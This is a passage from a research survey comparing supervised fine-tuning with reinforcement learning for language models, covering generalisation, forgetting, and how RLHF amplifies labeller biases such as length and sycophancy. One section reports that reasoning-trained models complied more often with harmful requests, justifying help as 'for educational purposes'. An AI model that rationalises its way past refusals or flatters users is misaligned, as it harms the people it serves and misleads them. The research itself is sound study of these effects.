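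Ren and colleagues also looked for when more training starts to do harm. Sixteen epochs with a learning rate that gradually fell to zero caused no general decline. When the learning rate stayed constant, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. Doubling this constant rate caused a broad decline, including in mathematics, and responses became longer again. In this setting, overfitting therefore required an unusually aggressive schedule.

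These results are a reason not to judge SFT by a checkpoint from the middle of the dip, but they don't show that long training is always safe. The examples all had checked answers and detailed reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on unfamiliar facts made a model forget facts it had known.

### Which solutions the model learns from

Ren and colleagues next changed the training solutions. One version kept the final explanation and answer but removed the long reasoning before them. Another used human-written solutions to the same problems. These solutions were typically short and sometimes skipped steps. A third kept the long reasoning but replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

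| Training solutions | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning by a model | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning on Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

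The Countdown result is striking because the game involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to general procedures in the reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake. SFT therefore generalised from a toy game to science questions, contrary to the slogan that it only memorises.

Fine-tuning on human-written solutions made the model worse on all four tests, including mathematics. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, and missing steps could teach a model to skip steps. But the human solutions also differed from the model-written ones in how closely they resembled text that a Qwen model would produce, and the experiment doesn't show which difference made the model worse. Either way, fine-tuning on people's answers to suitable problems can be worse than no fine-tuning.

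Transfer also depended on the model's own ability. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same long reasoning examples. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved broadly, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or became worse on every test. Smaller models also kept writing very long responses throughout training, as if they had learned the form of the reasoning without the method. Size alone does not reliably predict how well SFT will transfer, since InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the largest Qwen model but was weaker at reasoning to begin with, and training on Countdown barely improved its mathematics.

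Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems, with the same base model and number of training steps. SFT on long reasoning did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on more general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, since the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. The SFT model also learned from a larger model's solutions, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts.

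### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Training on long mathematical reasoning also made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave three models 300 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and all three complied much more often afterwards. Versions trained on the same problems and final solutions, but without the reasoning, became only slightly less safe, so the reasoning must account for most of the difference.

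Before fine-tuning, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they would begin with a warning and then justify helping, for instance by saying the information was "for educational purposes". A program that searched for such phrases found them in 6.3% of responses before fine-tuning, 31.0% after training without long reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. The program can miss cases or flag responses wrongly, but the differences are large.

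Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and treated their own refusals as another obstacle. The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, but SFT had spread a habit from one kind of task to another, as it did with the insecure code in the work on emergent misalignment. Testing only the models' reasoning would have made the training look successful. This part of the study compared different SFT data, so it is not evidence that RLVR would have been safer.

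### Matching the amount of data

Comparisons between SFT and RL often give both methods the same problems and treat that as equal data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* points out that this puts SFT at a disadvantage. In a typical set-up, an SFT model trains on one correct solution to each problem, while an RL model generates eight solutions and learns from all of them, including the wrong ones.

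The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, covering science, planning, common sense and other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. The researchers then built SFT datasets that matched the RL run in three ways:

- One correct solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL gave about 10,000 labelled pairs.
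- As many correct solutions to each problem as the model had found during RL gave about 39,000.
- As many solutions as RL had generated in total, right or wrong, gave about 138,000.

The first dataset was smaller than the original, which had about 15,000 pairs, but gave better results outside mathematics. The researchers suggest that learning solutions to problems beyond the model's ability may do harm. SFT came close to RL with the second dataset and matched it with the third.

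The third dataset succeeded even though about 71% of its solutions had the wrong final answer. The researchers suggest that such solutions still contain useful steps. More variety also seems to have helped. Training for three epochs on only the 39,000 correct solutions took nearly as much computation as one epoch on all 138,000, but the results outside mathematics were worse.

This result can be reconciled with the benefit of repetition that Ren and colleagues found if a model needs several passes to learn difficult material and also benefits from seeing more than one method for each problem. Ren and colleagues reduced the number of problems, while the matching study kept the problems and reduced the number of different solutions to each. The solutions Ren and colleagues used were also long reasoning by a larger model, which is harder to learn in one pass.

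*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* examined the second idea by having a language model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. This identified 138 methods. The solutions generated during RL covered 137 of them. A dataset with eight solutions per problem from the RL-trained model covered 132, and one with a single solution per problem covered 101. Models trained on more solutions used the rarer methods more often in the tests and solved more questions with them.

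The paper also gives a mathematical argument that rare methods matter. In a simplified model where each problem has $K$ valid methods, SFT does well on new problems that need a given method if that method's share of the training solutions is at least $1/\log K$. If the share is $1/K$ or less, SFT succeeds at most half the time. For $K = 100$ these thresholds are about 22% and 1%, although the proof applies to large $K$ and gives little information about exact values. Reinforcement learning does well in both cases, partly because the proof assumes that it optimises the exact average reward over all answers. Real training relies on samples and can miss a method that is rare among them.

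### Dependence on an RL-trained teacher

Whether SFT matched RL depended heavily on which model wrote the solutions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* used solutions from the model that had just been through RL and from Qwen3-14B, which is larger and stronger. The table gives average scores outside mathematics for SFT on each source and on the best mixture. For comparison, the original model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

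| Source of SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | Matched to all RL rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture | 40.1 (70% from the RL-trained model) | 44.4 (90% from the RL-trained model) |

SFT recovered 99% of RL's improvement when trained on solutions from the RL-trained model, but only 29% when trained on the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B. The best mixture scored 0.6 points above RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, which could add further variation, so it is safer to conclude that the best mixture matched RL than that it outperformed it.

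The dependence was weaker with another base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. RL scored 42.5, while SFT scored 42.1 with training on the RL-trained model's solutions, 39.7 with training on Qwen3-14B's solutions and 42.6 with an even mixture of the two.

These results show that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises as well as one trained with RL. They don't show that a developer could have skipped RL, because the best SFT data came from a model already trained with it, as did the worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. Ren and colleagues did not need to run RL themselves, but they needed a strong reasoning model to write the solutions. They got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained largely through RL.

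The benchmark averages in the matching study also need care, because some of them probably measure answer format. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve benchmarks, has ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B only 1.1%. A model can score that far below chance if the scoring program often fails to find its answer. Three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, account for about four fifths of RL's total gain, and the original model had scored around 10% on two of them. Part of RL's gain may therefore come from stating answers more clearly rather than from better reasoning. The breakdown by benchmark covers only the smaller datasets, so it is unclear how much this affects the matched comparison.

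### Conditions that decided the outcome

Changing the SFT data often made more difference than changing the training method. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, SFT succeeded 6% of the time when trained on bare answers and 86% when trained on worked reasoning, while RL reached 80%. SFT failed to generalise when the training prompts never varied, when the answers omitted the reasoning, when training stopped during the dip, or when the base model was too weak to learn more than the form of the solutions. RL failed when the starting model could not produce an answer to reward, or when SFT had already tied the model to the old rule. The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises fits one common set-up well, in which SFT uses short answers and a single prompt template.

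None of these studies varied annotation bias. The fixed card values and direction names resemble an annotation artifact, since a model can rely on them throughout training and fail when they change, but they come from the task design rather than labellers' habits. The human-written solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment are closer to annotation bias, but they differed from the alternatives in quality, length and style together, and the researchers did not measure which habits the model picked up.

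Most of the successful SFT datasets had also been filtered for correct answers. Such a filter removes a labeller's arithmetic mistakes but keeps any habit that doesn't make the answer wrong, such as a flattering opening or a needlessly confident tone. The tests would also miss these habits, because they score only the answer.

A direct test would be to put a known bias into the labels and train models on them with both SFT and RL. Suppose the people who write the solutions always misread "20% more than" as "20% of". SFT on their solutions would teach the mistake, while RLVR with a correct answer key would penalise it. If the same people had also written the answer key, RLVR would reward the mistake on every such problem, and the trained model would probably repeat it on new ones.

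## Why learning from the model's own answers might generalise better

In these experiments, SFT came closest to matching RL when its data came from models that RL had already trained, so the result doesn't explain what RL contributed in the first place. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and most of them depend on the model training on its own answers. Nearly all of their experiments use RLVR. Many also measure how well a model keeps its old skills, and keeping those skills can raise its scores on unfamiliar tests even if it hasn't become better at generalising.

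### Errors that compound

The oldest explanation comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings always show the car in the middle of its lane, so when the program drifts towards the kerb, it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake. SFT has a similar gap, known as exposure bias. In training, the model only continues text that labellers wrote, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself.

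Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers once it has. It will average about 4.9 wrong steps in an answer of 100 steps and about 18.8 in an answer of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A model that always recovered at the next step would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps. The standard remedy in robotics is to let the learner act, ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and train on those corrections. Errors then grow only in proportion to length. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that this kind of training can work better even when the same expert supplies the labels, so the benefit need not come from better labels.

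The argument applies only partly to text. A car that leaves the road may be unable to return, but pretraining includes many texts with mistakes and corrections, so a language model may be able to recover from its own mistakes, and one odd word rarely ruins an answer. Models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, though researchers disagree about the cause. The argument applies best to long calculations, where an early wrong number makes every later step wrong unless the model corrects it.

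Both SFT and RL models write phrases such as "Let me recheck", but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* that only RL models go on to correct their mistakes reliably. They cite another team's experiment in which models changed wrong answers to right ones at a rate of 3% to 5%, whatever the share of corrections in the SFT data. Other work they cite suggests this is because SFT models practise on other writers' mistakes instead of their own.

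In their own arithmetic experiments, RL improved the model's decisions about whether to keep an answer or try again more than it improved the attempts themselves. They attribute this to the reward, which applies equally to an attempt and to the decision that follows, whereas a KL penalty adds up over tokens. An attempt of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms to the penalty and the decision only one. They argue that SFT resembles the KL penalty in this respect. However, the RL update for a correct rollout also has one equally weighted term per token, so it has the same form as the SFT update for the same answer. The difference therefore more likely comes from which answers the model trains on.

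SFT can also teach models some ability to recover from mistakes. Ren and colleagues trained models on another model's long solutions, and those models learned to check their own work more often. Practising on its own mistakes may therefore help a model without being essential.

### Smaller movement from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that RL does less damage because it changes the model less. In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, the starting model gave a short correct answer (A) 50% of the time, a correct answer with a friendly opening (B) 20% and a false answer (C) 30%. Ideally, RLVR without a KL penalty removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model gives A 71% of the time and B 29%. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting model is $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on B alone also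 produces a model that is always right, but its KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards of 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. SFT instead trains the model to match the labels, however far that moves it from the starting model.

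They tested the idea by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. They measured the language model's old skills on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new task with almost no change in old skills. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

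To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as right for a picture of an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained a little over half. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

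In the most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct digit labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, then used SFT to train it on those labels. The network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the answers a model learns to give, not on the training algorithm.

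### On-policy data without a KL penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The SFT answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, and a checker removed the wrong ones. The table shows, in points, the gain in accuracy on the task each model trained on, followed by the average change on other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that uses each answer's reward directly, without comparing it with the rewards of other answers.

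| Model and training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic game | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
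| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic game | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Models trained with SFT learned instruction-following better than those trained with RL, but they lost other skills whichever task they were trained on. Models trained with GRPO lost almost none, though Llama lost 3.4 points when trained on instruction-following. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except, again, for Llama on that task, so the penalty can't be the main reason RL preserved old skills.

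This result is surprising because people usually expect the SFT objective to keep old behaviour. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy, and this penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to anything the target does. KL-regularised RL minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which lets a model concentrate on one part of the target and abandon the rest. Lambert explains that in practice the two differ in where the samples come from, which is the target in SFT and the model itself in RL.

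Chen and colleagues explain the reversal with a one-dimensional simulation. The target has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single hump that starts on the old one, it has to move or stretch, and it forgets less under the forward divergence, as is usually expected. To gain 0.9 in overlap with the new hump, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under the forward divergence and 0.70 under the reverse. But if the model has two humps, the reverse divergence moves the spare one to the new task and leaves the overlap with old knowledge almost intact, while under the forward divergence the model loses 0.12 of that overlap. A large language model probably has many such components. Still, the simulation shows only that RL can forget less, and the result depends on how many humps the model is assumed to have.

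Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. When they fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled from the model before training, the models forgot a great deal. This is hard to reconcile with the account in *RL's Razor*. According to the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, the distribution of these samples is the closest to the starting model.

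A likely reason is that SFT on a limited sample fits the particular answers in it and overshoots the distribution they came from. Results with a lower learning rate support this. The models forgot less, but they did not reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

When Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch and ran ordinary SFT on the correct ones, Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of standard SFT with little or no forgetting. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without a full RL run. On-policy data has the best experimental support of these explanations, although its link to KL divergence is unsettled. However, it best explains why a model retains what it started with, including any bias.

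### The weight on unlikely answers

Another explanation concerns how hard SFT pushes towards an answer the model finds unlikely. The policy gradient used in RL averages over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

For a labelled pair $(x, y^*)$, SFT follows the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Written as an average over the model's own answers, this becomes

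$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

because the sum behind the average multiplies each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which cancels the denominator. SFT is therefore a policy gradient with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for an exact match and zero for everything else. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.01, the reward is 100.

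That doesn't make the update 100 times larger than usual, because the model would produce this answer only once in 100 samples and the two factors cancel. The relevant comparison is with an ordinary reward of 1. The table shows how strongly each method raises the target's logit, the raw score the model uses to compute the target's probability.

| Probability of the target | Implied reward in SFT | Push from SFT | Average push with a reward of 1 |
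|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT changes the model most when the training answers least resemble what it would write. Those answers may include a labeller's odd phrasing as well as new knowledge. RL barely moves the model towards such answers and reinforces what it already does fairly often.

Dynamic fine-tuning, a method from Wu and colleagues, removes this weight by multiplying the loss on each target token by the model's current probability for that token, which is treated as a constant. The push then falls from the value in the table's third column to the value in the fourth. The targets still come from the labeller, so the method doesn't provide on-policy data.

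The derivation is exact, but it doesn't show that the weight harms generalisation. A large push on unlikely answers also lets SFT teach a model something new. Without it, the model would be slow to pick up one labeller's eccentric habit, but equally slow to learn an unfamiliar method. Training would still easily reinforce a habit that the model already shares with its labellers.

### Learning from wrong answers

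As in the question about 91, SFT lowers the probability of right and wrong alternatives alike, because it uses no examples of what to avoid. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four possible tokens at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the third being the target. One step of SFT changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. If the target is "coffee" in "I like coffee", SFT lowers the probability of "tea" in the same way as that of a nonsensical word.

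This matters whenever a problem has several right answers. In the card game, a king, a queen, a 4 and an ace make 24 as 10 + 10 + 4 × 1 or as (10 + 10 + 4) ÷ 1. If the labelled pair contains the first formula, SFT makes the second less likely, whereas a checker would reward both. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* suggests that this difference is why RL could restore skills that SFT had damaged.

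GRPO goes further and pushes down wrong answers directly. It subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so if three of eight rollouts are right, those three get a positive weight and the other five a negative one. To find out whether these negative examples protect old skills, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Only correct answers | Correct and wrong answers |
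|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. REINFORCE preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In this experiment, forgetting therefore depended largely on the source of the answers and little on the use of negative examples. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results also count against another team's explanation that RL preserves skills because of how it weights answers.

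Wrong answers may matter more for learning the new task. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic game, Llama gained 60.4 points with GRPO but only 7.5 with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers and so has no direct way to make wrong ones less likely. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so negative examples may account for only part of the gap. Making wrong answers less likely also can't be essential for generalisation, since in the matching study described earlier, SFT on every rollout, most of them wrong, generalised about as well as RL.

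### Restoring what SFT removed

RL after SFT can seem to generalise when it only restores skills that SFT damaged. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* tracked this pattern in the card game. During SFT, Llama's performance with the changed card values peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800. The models had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50, so the gains between then and the peak seem to reflect better arithmetic.

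RL recovered some of the performance the models lost after the peak but never exceeded the peak. On this evidence, a developer who stopped SFT at the peak would have done better on the changed rule than one who ran both stages. But finding the peak requires a test with changed rules, because loss on held-out games with the original values kept improving after it. RL needs no such test, and the researchers compare it to an automatic safeguard.

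The recovery worked only from checkpoints where the model solved between about 40% and 80% of the original games. The researchers suspect that PPO needs a mix of successes and failures. If nearly every rollout gets the same reward, the rewards contain little information about what to change. These results cover only one game, though, and Chu and colleagues' large gains in navigating new cities show that RL can sometimes improve a model well beyond its starting checkpoint.

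### Changes inside the model

Two studies looked in the models' weights and activations for the difference. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* split weight matrices into directions and the strength of each. The strengths hardly changed in either stage, while the directions rotated. Performance on the changed rule varied with the rotation.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the activations of models trained with RL and with SFT. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either GRPO, an RL method, or SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B. They then trained a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several models with one shared set of features and shows which features belong mainly to one model. SFT added many features to the original model and suppressed some existing ones. Most of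 the prominent new features appeared early in training and stayed. RL added far fewer, and the most prominent ones kept changing until late in training. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that RLVR left the representations of most concepts nearly unchanged, but it did not compare RLVR with SFT.

The models' scores are consistent with this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it scored 86.9% before training, 90.7% after RL and 79.4% after SFT.

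Shi and colleagues also looked for features that cause RL models to generalise. They collected questions that the RL model got right and the original model got wrong. Across five benchmarks, they found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active in the RL version on these questions. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Amplifying them in the original models led those models to answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

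The choice of questions makes these figures hard to interpret. The RL model started with 100% on them and the original model with 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the original model's. On PIQA, one of two further benchmarks, each question has two options, so whenever the original model changed its answer, the new answer was correct. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features used here.

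In the comparison with SFT, both methods used the same problems, but the SFT solutions came from another model and the SFT learning rate was 50 times higher. Either difference could produce more new features. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that changes in activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. The feature study plausibly describes what happens inside a model when it forgets, but it is weaker evidence about why RL avoids forgetting.

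### SFT with some of the same advantages

If these explanations are right, SFT should improve when it pushes the model less hard or preserves more of the original model. Li and colleagues tried the first approach with a method called GEM. In its simplest form, GEM takes probability only from the model's most likely token and stops once the target is the most likely. In the four-token example, "tea" would keep most of its probability unless it was the most likely token. The version they used in experiments is more gradual.

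They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on chat answers written by other models. Individual answers were about as good with GEM as with the standard loss, but GEM's were more varied, which helped when the model could make many attempts. With 100 attempts per programming problem, the model trained with GEM solved 82.5% of problems, compared with 75.5% for the one trained with the standard loss. Average performance on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with the standard loss. Less aggressive training therefore reduced forgetting even though the answers came from other models.

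GEM would weaken an annotation bias only slightly. With Li and colleagues' setting, the ideal model raises each probability in the labels to the power of 0.7 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A habit found in 85% of the labels would then appear in about 77% of the model's answers.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, October 2026) describes SFT-as-context, a method that leaves the original model unchanged. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response. The paper tests 19 pairs of models. The table shows averages for some of the tests.

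| Test | Original model | SFT model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Following instructions, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Recognising that a text isn't about food, nutrition models | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

The method recovers most of both models' strengths. In the last row, models fine-tuned to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals assigned carbohydrates even to "Hello, world!", and the original models usually caught this. But every question needs two models and two answers, and SFT itself generalises no better than before. The instruction also suggests that the original model may leave some biases in place, because an overconfident tone or a flattering opening isn't a concrete error.

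### Which explanations apply to RLHF

RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, so the arguments that need only on-policy data should apply to it too. Whatever the source of the reward, the training data includes the model's own mistakes, and training avoids the large weight on unlikely answers. But practice in recovering from mistakes helps only if a corrected answer earns a higher reward than one that stays confidently wrong. A checker ensures this reliably for mathematics, while a reward model does so only as well as the people whose comparisons it learned from.

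The argument about small movements applies less well to RLHF. The proof in *RL's Razor* assumes that all successful answers earn the same reward, which is why RLVR can keep A and B in their original ratio. In the earlier example, the reward model scored B at 2 and A at 1. Without a KL penalty, RLHF at its optimum would give B every time, 1.61 nats from the starting model, which is also where SFT on B ends. A penalty with $\beta = 1$ reduces the distance to about 0.35 nats, but the model then still gives the false answer 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues found the penalty mostly unnecessary in RLVR, but that may not hold for RLHF. They also cite earlier reports of forgetting after RLHF, including the InstructGPT paper.

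RLHF, like RLVR, can make poor answers less likely, but in RLHF a poor answer is one that the reward model scores below average. In the same example, an algorithm that compares answers would make the plain correct answer A less likely whenever most of the other rollouts were B. The studies of internal features and of restored skills both used automatic checks, and neither tested a reward model trained on human preferences.

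## What preference labels pass on to RLHF models

The comparisons that train a reward model reflect the labellers' habits and mistakes, just as written answers do. Reinforcement learning can then turn a mild preference in the comparisons into consistent behaviour in the finished model.

### How a 65% preference grows

Suppose that every prompt has a long answer and a short one, that the two are equally good, and that annotators choose the long one 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of being chosen:

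$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

If the model starts out giving both answers equally often, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(\text{long})}{\pi(\text{short})} = e^{0.62/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a long answer are 1.86 to 1, so the model gives the long answer 65% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 488 to 1, so the model gives it 99.8% of the time. SFT on demonstrations that are long 65% of the time would produce long answers only 65% of the time.

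If RLHF starts from an SFT model that already gives the long answer 65% of the time, that bias compounds with the bias from the preference labels, and the share of long answers rises to 78% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the annotators' choices exactly, that their preference is the same on every prompt, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops well short of it. The comparison with SFT also assumes that the developer samples answers according to their probabilities. Taking the SFT model's most probable answer instead would produce the long one every time.

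RLHF amplifies good preferences in the same way. If annotators prefer a correct answer to a wrong one only 60% of the time, and the model gives the two equally often before RLHF, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the correct answer 98% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without it. The optimal policy changes the share by

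$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The trait becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Even a model that almost never shows the trait can come to show it often if $\beta$ is small. Shapira and colleagues consider such a model nearly safe from amplification because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, but in the length example, a model that starts with 1% long answers ends with 1.8% if $\beta = 1$ and 83% if $\beta = 0.1$.

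When the KL penalty is strong, whether training makes a type of answer more or less common depends on its average log-odds in the comparisons, so a few nearly unanimous judgments can outweigh a majority of mild preferences. Suppose a flattering answer wins 60% of the time against each of nine honest answers and 1% of the time against a tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so training would make flattery a little less common.

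### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented case of this kind. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. The first, WebGPT, contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. The second ranks answers on the technical forum Stack Exchange by upvotes. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts designed to make one better than the other.

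| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

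Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers of similar length to separate the effect of length from other improvements. On WebGPT, almost all of PPO's gain in reward disappeared. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Models trained with this formula did about as well against SFT as those trained with the real reward model.

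Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than those from the model trained with the length-only reward. Training for length while staying close to the SFT model apparently improved the answers in other ways.

WebGPT had the mildest preference for length but the largest increase. The formula shows how this could happen. A choice rate of 55.7% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.04, that difference would turn even odds into about 300 to 1.

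The reward model had also exaggerated the preference for longer answers before reinforcement learning began. Its confidence stayed low on most of the comparisons, and in most of those it learned easily, the longer answer had won. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. This resembles the shortcuts in NLI, where a simple cue was easier to learn than the task.

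The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and related methods, found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Agreement with the user

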